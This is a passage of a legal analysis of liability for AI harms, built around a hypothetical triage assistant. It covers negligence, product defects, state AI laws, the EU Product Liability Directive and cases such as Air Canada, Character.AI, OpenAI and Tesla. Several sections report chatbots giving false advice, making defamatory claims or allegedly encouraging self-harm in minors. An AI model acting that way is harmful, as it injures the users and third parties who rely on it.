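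Because the formula adds everyone's losses together, it could justify a cheaper system that puts a minority in greater danger, which Simpson and Müller would not allow. The formula also counts losses that the defendant may never have to pay. A vendor worth $20 million cannot lose more than that, so monitoring would save it only 3% × $20 million, or $600,000. The vendor therefore has a financial reason to skip a $2 million precaution that the law requires. Partly for this reason, Van der Merwe and colleagues favour regulation before harm occurs.

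### Custom, standards and a company's own promises

Companies accused of carelessness often reply that they did what everyone else in the industry does. Hand rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two coal barges had sunk in a storm off the New Jersey coast after the tugs towing them, which had no working radio receivers, missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Hand held the owner liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says the case depended on the cost of a receiver compared with the value of the lost cargo. The triage vendor could likewise lose even if none of its competitors tested for heart attacks without chest pain.

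Custom still counts as evidence, though it tends to help claimants more than defendants. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards or best practices as a strong sign of negligence. If a company has broken a safety statute meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court may treat the violation as conclusive proof of negligence. Unless a legislature has decided otherwise, courts usually regard compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid a finding of negligence.

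Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* gives examples of when compliance does not help a company in disputes over punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation in order to punish. In a 2008 case against DaimlerChrysler, the company had followed industry standards but knew about a remaining risk and neither warned people nor fixed it. A vendor that held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but hid the one-in-50 weakness from hospitals would be in much the same position.

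A company's own documents can also set the level of care. Och warns that claimants may cite internal AI policies and public statements about best practice as promises the company failed to keep. Suppose the vendor claims on its website that it tests every release on all major groups of patients, but its engineers skipped the last test to meet a deadline. The patient's lawyer would show the jury both the web page and the empty test log. Och advises companies to adopt realistic policies that match the level of risk and describe what staff actually do. This is sound advice for companies, but it may also encourage them to promise less. A vendor with no policy would have no broken promise to explain, though under *The T.J. Hooper* it could still lose for failing to test.

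### Is the NIST framework precise enough?

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States. Courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, so a claimant can use the NIST framework to show what a reasonable company does, even though no statute requires companies to follow it. Fryc goes further, writing that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, but the evidence for this is thin. The two decisions that Fryc quotes on negligence involve a school district and a cruise line. They show that courts will consider advisory guidelines, but not that any court has judged an AI company by the NIST framework.

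Choi doubts that the framework could serve this purpose. It lists broad goals, such as safety, fairness and explainability, but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". It also states that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risks. Two companies could therefore both follow it while taking very different amounts of care.

In the triage case, each side is right about a different kind of failure. The NIST framework is useful against companies that did almost nothing and much less useful in a close case. NIST recommends that companies test systems under conditions like those of actual use. If the vendor never tried the assistant on emergency patients, the patient's expert could point to that passage, and a jury would understand it. But if the vendor tested it, found the one-in-50 weakness and sold it with a warning on page 212 of the manual, the framework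 would help less, because it gives no acceptable error rate and does not specify how prominent a warning should be.

Choi suggests borrowing the customary care standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. A doctor is liable only for departing from the profession's established practices, and following those of a respectable minority is enough to avoid liability. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI because methods change quickly and experts disagree about which are best. Experts would have to testify about what the industry does, which would make its practices more public. Courts could still condemn plainly unacceptable conduct without waiting for a consensus.

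But this standard gives up much of the protection that *The T.J. Hooper* provides. Medicine has had a long time to develop its customs, and its licensing bodies can discipline doctors. AI vendors have had only a few years, and competition to release products quickly has shaped their customs. If hardly any vendors test for unusual symptoms, a customary standard could excuse them all. A court would probably also judge the nurse by what competent nurses normally do, so once most nurses accept the assistant's rankings without checking them, that habit could become the custom.

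### State laws that reward following a standard

A legislature can decide in advance how much protection a standard gives. It has three main tools:

- A **safe harbour** shields a company that follows a stated practice from some or all liability.
- An **affirmative defence** defeats a claim if the company proves that it meets certain conditions.
- A **rebuttable presumption** makes the court assume that the company took reasonable care until the other side proves otherwise.

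The presumption of care may change less than it seems to, because a claimant in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness. It matters mostly if courts respond to it by demanding stronger evidence.

Colorado was the first US state to try this for AI. Its 2024 AI Act required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, which they could show by running a risk-management programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Developers and deployers who followed a recognised framework also had an affirmative defence if the state attorney general sued. In May 2026, before these rules took effect, Colorado replaced the act with a law that drops the duty of care, the required risk-management programme and the affirmative defences. The new law instead gives companies 60 days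 to correct most violations before the attorney general can sue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

Texas's AI law, *H.B. No. 149* (Texas Legislature, 2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026 and includes a defence for companies that discover their own violations. A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation in one of several ways, such as adversarial testing or user feedback. An internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Fryc describes the law as protecting companies that comply with the NIST framework, but the defence doesn't cover a company that complies without finding the violation. The law separately presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed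 a framework.

These protections apply only when the Texas attorney general sues for penalties, which range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have corrected to $200,000 for one it could not. Many of the law's prohibitions also require intent, such as an intent to discriminate unlawfully. An injured patient cannot sue under this law, and the vendor cannot use the law's defence against the patient's ordinary negligence claim.

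Under the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026), a company that conformed to the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would have been presumed to meet the bill's related requirements, and a company that met the requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. Both presumptions concerned only algorithmic discrimination. The bill has not become law, and it went into a House committee's inactive file in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *WA HB2157* (2026).

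| Law or bill | Status | What following a framework does | Would it protect the vendor from the patient's negligence claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Repealed before it took effect | Shows reasonable care and gives a defence against the attorney general | No |
| Colorado, 2026 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Nothing stated | No |
| Texas, H.B. 149 | In force | Gives a defence if an internal review finds the violation | No |
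| Washington, HB 2157 | Did not pass | Creates a presumption of reasonable care about discrimination | No |

Fryc also describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that come closer to the triage case, because they would give developers a safe harbour from product liability lawsuits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system according to industry best practice and send the attorney general a data sheet listing the foreseeable risks it had found and what it had done about them. Deployers would only have to adopt a risk-management framework that incorporates outside standards.

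The best argument for such laws is that liability can discourage testing. If a vendor tests its assistant and documents the one-in-50 weakness, a patient can use that document against it. A vendor can avoid creating this evidence by not testing. Some legal protection for vendors that test and report their results would make testing less risky for them. Small vendors may also prefer a clear list of tasks to a general instruction to be reasonable.

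If following a standard protects companies from liability, they may comply only on paper. Few respondents to NTIA's consultation discussed safe harbours, and some doubted that companies should have one for harm their systems cause. The Future Society warned NTIA of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit mainly to avoid liability. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that formal compliance procedures let Japanese officials overlook uncomfortable nuclear safety problems before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A certified vendor could likewise overlook its one-in-50 weakness.

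A safe harbour should therefore depend on what a company did about the weaknesses it found, and should not cover any it concealed. The data sheet in the Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills is a step in this direction, provided someone in the attorney general's office reads it. A rebuttable presumption carries less risk than full immunity, because the patient can still produce the test results and argue that no careful vendor would have sold the product.

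### Blaming the AI in court

Some companies have tried a different defence, arguing that the AI system did the harm and they did not. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after the trip. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. According to *AI and Liability*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website.

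The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and it awarded about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts. It is a better guide to claims against the hospital than to claims against the laboratory, because it concerned a company speaking directly to its own customer.

A court in Munich, Germany, reached a similar result on different grounds. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they display, so the companies running them had to act only after someone reported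 an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich court instead held Google directly liable because the overview composed new statements that were Google's own.

According to the advertising news site PPC Land, the court reasoned that the overviews had their own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source cited did not mention the publishers. If Google were not liable, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because no website had made the false statements. The publishers had complained to Google twice on 2 February, and a search eight days later still produced similar text.

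Google argued that users know AI answers can be wrong and can check the links. The court replied that a casual reader may take a complete statement at face value, and that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if people had to verify every answer. The same reasoning weakens a vendor's claim that the nurse could always have checked the ranking, since hospitals buy the assistant to save nurses time. But the reasoning applies less strongly to a nurse, who, unlike most search engine users, has a professional duty to check and a patient to examine.

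For now, the Munich ruling does not support Vetrugno's conclusion that companies in every industry must answer for whatever their generative systems tell the public. The case was about reputation, not physical injury, and the court granted an interim injunction without awarding damages for negligence. Two of the publishers' claims failed. Google was set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice may take up a related question in a case from Hamm. In the United States, a law called Section 230 protects online services from many claims over content that other people supply. Choi reports substantial doubts that it covers AI output, because the system generates the text itself, which is similar to the Munich court's reasoning.

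Legislatures have begun to rule out the excuse as well. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault. The vendor, for example, could argue that the nurse should have noticed the symptoms, and the patient would still have to prove that the vendor was careless. Colorado's new law contains a similar rule for important decisions about people in fields such as employment, lending and healthcare.

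### Dividing a $1 million loss

When several parties were careless, the court also has to decide how much each one pays. Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million. The jury assigns 30% of the fault to the vendor for selling a poorly tested product, 50% to the hospital for leaving one nurse in charge, and 20% to the patient for ignoring the symptoms for half a day. But the hospital is insolvent and uninsured.

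In most US states, a partly careless victim still recovers, but the court deducts the victim's share of the fault. The patient is therefore entitled to $800,000. How much of it the patient can collect depends on the rule for defendants who cannot pay:

| Rule | Vendor pays | Hospital pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Several liability:** each defendant owes only its own share | $300,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
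| **Joint and several liability:** the patient can collect the full $800,000 from either defendant | $800,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| **Reallocation:** the vendor and the patient split the hospital's share in proportion to their own fault | $600,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| **Contributory negligence:** a victim with any fault recovers nothing | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the vendor could try to recover the $500,000 share from the hospital, but the claim would be worth little. Only a few US jurisdictions, including Maryland and Virginia, still apply contributory negligence, under which the patient would get nothing if they were even 1% at fault, even if both defendants could pay in full.

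Many states use compromises with a threshold, so one percentage point of fault can greatly change what a defendant owes. Nguyen and colleagues describe one rule under which a defendant is liable for the whole award only if it bears at least 51% of the fault. At 30%, the vendor would owe $300,000. If the jury had assigned 50% to the vendor and 30% to the hospital, the vendor would owe $500,000. At 51% and 29%, it would owe $800,000. A similar rule bars victims from recovering anything once their own share reaches 50%, which does not affect this patient.

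Under joint and several liability, the vendor pays 80% of the loss for 30% of the fault, while under several liability the patient bears 70% of the loss for 20% of the fault. Joint and several liability seems fairer here, because the vendor did business with the hospital and could have asked about its insurance, which the patient could not do during a heart attack. But it also gives claimants a reason to pursue the richest company that had even a small part in the accident.

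Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, partly because jurors may shift an AI system's share of the blame to the victim. Read literally, the proposal does not cover developers, so it would not help a patient if the developer is the only defendant able to pay.

The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, is more limited. It requires courts to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in claims under state anti-discrimination law, so it would not apply to the patient's negligence claim. It might apply if the assistant ranked women with heart attacks lower than men and a woman sued for discrimination. The law exempts many healthcare organisations and medical devices from its notice requirements, but the exemptions do not list the section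 on fault.

The law creates no new joint and several liability but leaves in place whatever existing law permits, although Goodwin writes that it rules out such liability. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's own discrimination. A vendor with more bargaining power could not use its standard terms to pass its share of liability to the hospital, but either company could still buy insurance.

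The main exception is that a developer is liable under this section only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. If the hospital used the triage assistant to decide which patients to admit overnight, the vendor could argue that it had sold the product only for ranking the queue. Goodwin expects developers to define intended uses more clearly in their contracts to reduce their liability. A hospital would then need to check that definition before using the assistant for a new purpose.

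## When is a developer liable without having been careless?

A developer can be liable without having been careless if its product was defective. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm that a defective product causes, so the injured person has to prove the defect but not that the company was careless. A few activities, such as storing explosives in a town, also carry strict liability, which applies however careful the person was. Some legal scholars want courts or legislators to add advanced AI to these activities.

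### Three kinds of defect

American courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's own design, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode. The manufacturer is liable even if it inspected every bottle with all possible care. This rule is truly strict but seldom applies to software, because every copy is normally identical. The triage patient could use it if the hospital's copy of the assistant had been corrupted during installation and no longer matched the version the vendor had tested.

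A **design defect** is present in every copy. The assistant's one-in-50 weakness would be a design defect if it met one of two tests:

- Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way.
- Under the *risk-utility test*, a product is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Many states also require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the company could have sold at an acceptable cost.

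The third kind is **failure to warn**. A product can be defective because it lacks adequate warnings about a risk the company knew or should have known about. If the vendor had told nurses that the assistant was unreliable for jaw pain, the nurse might have looked again.

Claims about design and warnings resemble negligence claims. If retraining the assistant would cost $100,000 and prevent $3 million of expected harm, the design fails the risk-utility test and the vendor fails Learned Hand's negligence test, both because retraining would cost less than the harm it would prevent. A standard based on what a developer "should have known" is also a standard of reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore describe American product liability as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies from state to state.

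Suing over the product still helps the patient, because they don't have to find out which engineer skipped a test, and a shop or distributor that sold the product can be liable even if it had no part in the design. The consumer-expectation test is also stricter than negligence, since a company can do everything reasonable and still sell a product that falls short of what its customers expect. But most patients have never heard of a triage assistant and have no particular expectation of its error rate. California's Supreme Court restricted the test for this reason in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how the parts of a car behaved in a collision.

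### Is a chatbot a product?

These tests apply only if the AI system is a product. As of 2024, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, the few American courts that had considered whether software is a product had usually held that it is not, unless it is part of a physical object. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of that view for chatbots.

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the service, which lets users converse with fictional characters. Garcia argued that the service was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words as speech.

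In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas the chatbots expressed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the service. The same theory would let the triage patient sue the laboratory as well as the vendor.

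Conway's distinction is clear for age checks but much less clear for what a chatbot tells people. If a chatbot assures a user that an aching jaw is harmless, its answer expresses an idea but also results from how the company trained the model. Higher courts will not resolve the question in this case, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement also meant that no jury decided whether the app was defective. Conway had decided only that the claims could continue if the facts were as Garcia alleged, and her ruling does not bind other courts. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable injury claims end in settlements, which is one reason the law develops slowly.

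### The suits against OpenAI

Families have brought similar claims against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They alleged that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him in detail and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that he misused the product in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help.

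State governments have also begun to sue. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes all the usual arguments for a design defect:

- **Consumer expectations:** ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence.
- **Risk and utility:** the dangers outweigh the benefits. The dangers on Florida's list run from deaths in the state to human extinction, which Florida says OpenAI's leaders have themselves named as a possible result of AI.
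- **Alternative design:** OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features, followed its scientists' advice on testing and kept its safety teams.

These are allegations, and the third argument is weak as it stands. The phrase "without the harm-causing features" does not describe a specific chatbot design, and keeping a safety team is part of how a company operates, not part of its product's design. Florida's complaint here is about careless conduct, and it also makes a separate negligence claim. The triage patient's expert could be more specific by retraining the assistant on heart attacks without chest pain and running both versions on the same records. This would show how many more heart attacks the new version would catch and how many other patients it would delay.

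The risk-utility argument raises a different problem when a product has many uses. A jury can weigh the benefits of a triage assistant because the assistant does one job. To judge ChatGPT as a whole, the jury would have to weigh deaths against everything that millions of people use the chatbot for. The comparison becomes manageable if the claimant challenges one feature, such as the memory that lets ChatGPT refer to earlier conversations.

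Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

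### The verdict against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a jury. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle, and the crash killed her and badly injured him.

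The court rejected the manufacturing-defect claim before trial, since the car was built as Tesla intended, but let the claims about design and warnings go ahead. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and admitted he was not watching the road.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million. Tesla owed about $43 million of that because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside.

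The case resembles the Uber crash in Tempe, except that the inattentive driver did not bear all the blame. The jury could treat McGee's inattention both as his own fault and as something Tesla should have designed for. The punitive award also shows how far an American "strict" liability case can depend on conduct, since more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed was punishment for its behavior.

### Europe's new product liability law

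The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product. The directive's recitals are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret its articles. According to the recitals in the approved text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI provider counts as the software's manufacturer.

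The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification after that date makes them new products. An update or an AI system's continued learning can result in such a modification. If the vendor began selling the triage assistant in 2025 and replaces its underlying model in 2027, the new rules could apply to the updated assistant.

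Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as having finished. Of the others, not counting Germany, eleven had drafts, seven were at an earlier stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law. The vote was scheduled for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

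A country's missed deadline matters because an EU directive does not by itself create duties between a patient and a private company. Until the country passes its law, its courts must interpret existing rules in line with the directive as far as they can, but those rules may not cover software.

### Whom the patient could claim from

The table shows how the directive would apply to the triage case.

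| Party | Liable to the patient under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes, as the manufacturer, if the assistant is defective |
| Laboratory | Yes, as a component manufacturer, if its model made the assistant defective |
| Importer or authorised representative in the EU | Yes, if the manufacturer of the defective product or component is outside the EU |
| Distributor | Only if no liable company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
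| Hospital | Only if it built the assistant itself or substantially modified it |
| Nurse | No |

The patient can claim the full amount from any liable company, and no contract can limit that right. The laboratory can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions, for example because the vendor's additional training taught the model to ignore jaw pain. If the hospital had retrained the assistant enough to count as its manufacturer, the hospital could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

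The nurse's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes. Under Article 13 of the European Union's directive, a company with a defective product remains fully liable to the victim even if somebody else's act or omission contributed to the harm. This rule counters the moral crumple zone, at least for compensation. However, a court may reduce the award because the patient was also at fault for ignoring the symptoms for half a day.

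### What counts as defective?

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, any ability it has to keep learning, the effect of other products connected to it, and, if it is meant to prevent harm, whether it failed to do so. The last factor was written with devices like smoke alarms in mind, but the patient could argue that a triage assistant is also meant to prevent harm.

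The recitals rule out two excuses. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a note about jaw pain in the manual would not be enough. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. EU legislators accepted Matthias's premise that makers cannot predict every error, but still made them liable.

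One missed heart attack still doesn't prove a defect, because the public is not entitled to expect a perfect assistant. The court would have to decide whether missing one in 50 is acceptable, perhaps by comparing the assistant with experienced nurses or competing products. Much of the evidence would be the same as in a negligence case, but if the error rate is too high, the vendor's efforts to reduce it are not a defense.

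Another uncertainty concerns information, which the recitals exclude from the meaning of "product". In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish to painful joints for two to five hours. The columnist had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a severe skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose chatbot gives bad medical advice might rely on this ruling, and courts have yet to decide whether it can. The newspaper is a poor comparison for a chatbot, which is software that composes its advice for each user, and a worse one for a triage assistant that puts patients in order.

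### Later updates

Manufacturers used to escape liability by proving that a defect arose after they sold the product. They can no longer do so if the defect comes from software they still control, including an update or the lack of a safety update. A manufacturer that is able to supply updates counts as having control. If the assistant worked well for a year and an automatic update then made it worse at recognising heart attacks, the vendor would be liable. The vendor would not be liable for harm that occurred because the hospital failed to install a fix the vendor had supplied.

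The directive holds the vendor liable if a product is unsafe because it lacks an update, but it does not require anyone to issue updates. This liability gives the vendor a reason to keep supporting old versions or to withdraw them.

### How the patient could prove the claim

The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in two ways. First, once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The vendor may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that a non-specialist can understand. Judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the material, but the vendor can no longer withhold everything just because it is secret.

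Second, the court must presume some facts unless the company disproves them. It presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

The second situation includes a product that lacks legally required logs. The AI Act's logging duty for stand-alone high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027, so until then the patient would have to rely on another law, such as the medical device rules. The third situation is meant for failures like an exploding bottle and would rarely cover a plausible but wrong ranking.

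If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Permanent heart damage is typical of delayed treatment, so the presumption would help the patient. To contest it, the vendor would have to produce the cardiologists' evidence that prompt treatment helps only 40% of such patients, and the patient could still lose.

In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to the recitals, which mention machine learning, claimants need not explain how an AI system works. This rule would help the triage patient more than anything else in the directive, because even the laboratory may be unable to explain the ranking.

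National laws may not all help claimants equally. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, Sweden interprets the presumptions as effectively reversing the burden of proof, which EU legislators said they wanted to avoid. Reed Smith notes that Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and doubts whether the directive allows it.

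### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence, a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere in the world, whether or not the company had it. For example, a vendor could not use the defence if a published study had shown that triage models perform badly on heart attacks without chest pain, even if it had never read the study, or if its own tests had found the weakness.

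The defence seems to conflict with the rule about unexpected behaviour. Suppose the assistant fails on a combination of symptoms, and no test could reasonably have revealed the failure. The vendor would say the defect was undiscoverable. The patient would reply that the real defect was the assistant's tendency to fail unpredictably, which every expert knew about. The patient's argument seems better, since the recitals address products that can develop unexpected behaviour. If courts accept it, AI developers will rarely be able to use the defence.

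Countries may abolish or restrict the defence. In August 2026, Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, listed nine countries that were keeping it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft law, like its existing law, has no such defence, so the outcome of the same patient's claim could depend on whether it was brought in Finland or Sweden.

### Harms the directive leaves out

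People, but not companies, can claim under the directive for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data they do not use for work. Jones Day notes that the directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage and the limits on liability for personal injury. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. If an AI system wrongly rejects someone for a job, or an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, the victim has to claim under another law.

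In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of these cases. It covered claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October.

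If the triage assistant was good enough but the hospital left one exhausted nurse to check every ranking, the patient has no claim under the Product Liability Directive, because the product was not defective. The patient must instead prove under national law that the hospital was careless, without the help the withdrawn proposal would have provided. That help would not have guaranteed compensation, because national courts would still have decided what counted as fault and which losses to compensate. But deployers make many of the decisions that lead to AI accidents, and the EU has made it easier to prove a case against manufacturers than against deployers.

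### Should advanced AI count as abnormally dangerous?

Some proposals would make developers liable even if their product had no defect. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains what this would change. In the Learned Hand example, monitoring still left an expected loss of $1 million, which patients bear under negligence but the vendor would bear under strict liability.

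Even under strict liability, companies would skip precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent, as the vendor would with the review by doctors. But strict liability would make companies consider precautions whose absence a court would never notice, and give them a reason to stop selling products whose harm exceeds their benefits.

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, judges consider how great the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is, and how common it is. Training the most powerful models might qualify, because few companies do it and the possible harm is very large. A triage assistant almost certainly would not, since better testing could remove much of its risk.

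Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges would go even that far. Courts rarely add to the list, and they usually refuse to apply this kind of liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. The second limit matters less for a model on the developer's servers, which the developer still controls, than for one anybody can download.

### Gabriel Weil's punitive damages

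In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil supports strict liability for advanced AI but thinks it is not enough. Ordinary damages give a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company could pay, and after the worst disasters there might be no courts left to award damages.

Weil's solution is to charge for the risk earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. The basic arithmetic is:

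punitive damages = (probability of the catastrophe × its cost) / probability of the smaller accident

Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe that nobody could pay for. The expected loss is $1 million. If the model also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that ends in court, the punitive award for that accident should be $100 million, so that the company's expected payment equals the expected loss it imposed on everyone else.

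The one-in-a-million estimate is a problem because there is no record of past catastrophes to check it against. If the true figure is one in ten million, the award should be $10 million. Weil's supporters can answer that the present rule also relies on an estimate, because leaving the risk out of the award treats it as zero. That is a good reason to count the risk somehow, but it doesn't show that a jury's estimate would be reliable.

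American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident had caused $5 million of harm, Weil's award would be 20 times the compensation. Legislators could allow punitive damages without malice or recklessness, but they could not change the constitutional limit. They might do better to charge developers a fee for the risk, although a regulator would then have to make the same uncertain estimate before any accident.

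### Employees and dogs

Lawyers considering AI agents have looked to older rules about people who benefit from someone or something they cannot fully control. Under one such rule, an employer is liable when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that employee well. If a nurse carelessly gives a patient too low a priority, the hospital pays. If an AI agent replaces the nurse and makes the same mistake, the hospital may owe nothing unless it was careless itself. The best argument for treating agents like employees is that it would be odd to let an organisation reduce its liability by replacing people with machines.

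Treating AI agents like employees is less strict than it first appears, because an employer is liable only when the employee did something wrong, and an agent cannot be careless in the human sense. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), suggest judging AI systems by objective standards of behaviour and holding the people and companies behind them responsible. If a system ranked a patient as low priority, a court could ask whether a competent nurse would have done the same. If many would have, the patient would lose. Reed and colleagues point out that agents are less predictable than employees, but this seems a reason for more liability rather than less.

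Animal law in common-law countries makes the keeper of a tiger strictly liable for the harm it does. The keeper of a dog is usually strictly liable only after learning that that particular dog is dangerous, although many American states have stricter rules for bites. A vendor whose tests had revealed the one-in-50 weakness would be like a keeper who already knew the dog was dangerous.

Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have developed this idea into what they call a canine framework, which Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes. It sorts AI systems by how risky they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them:

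| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
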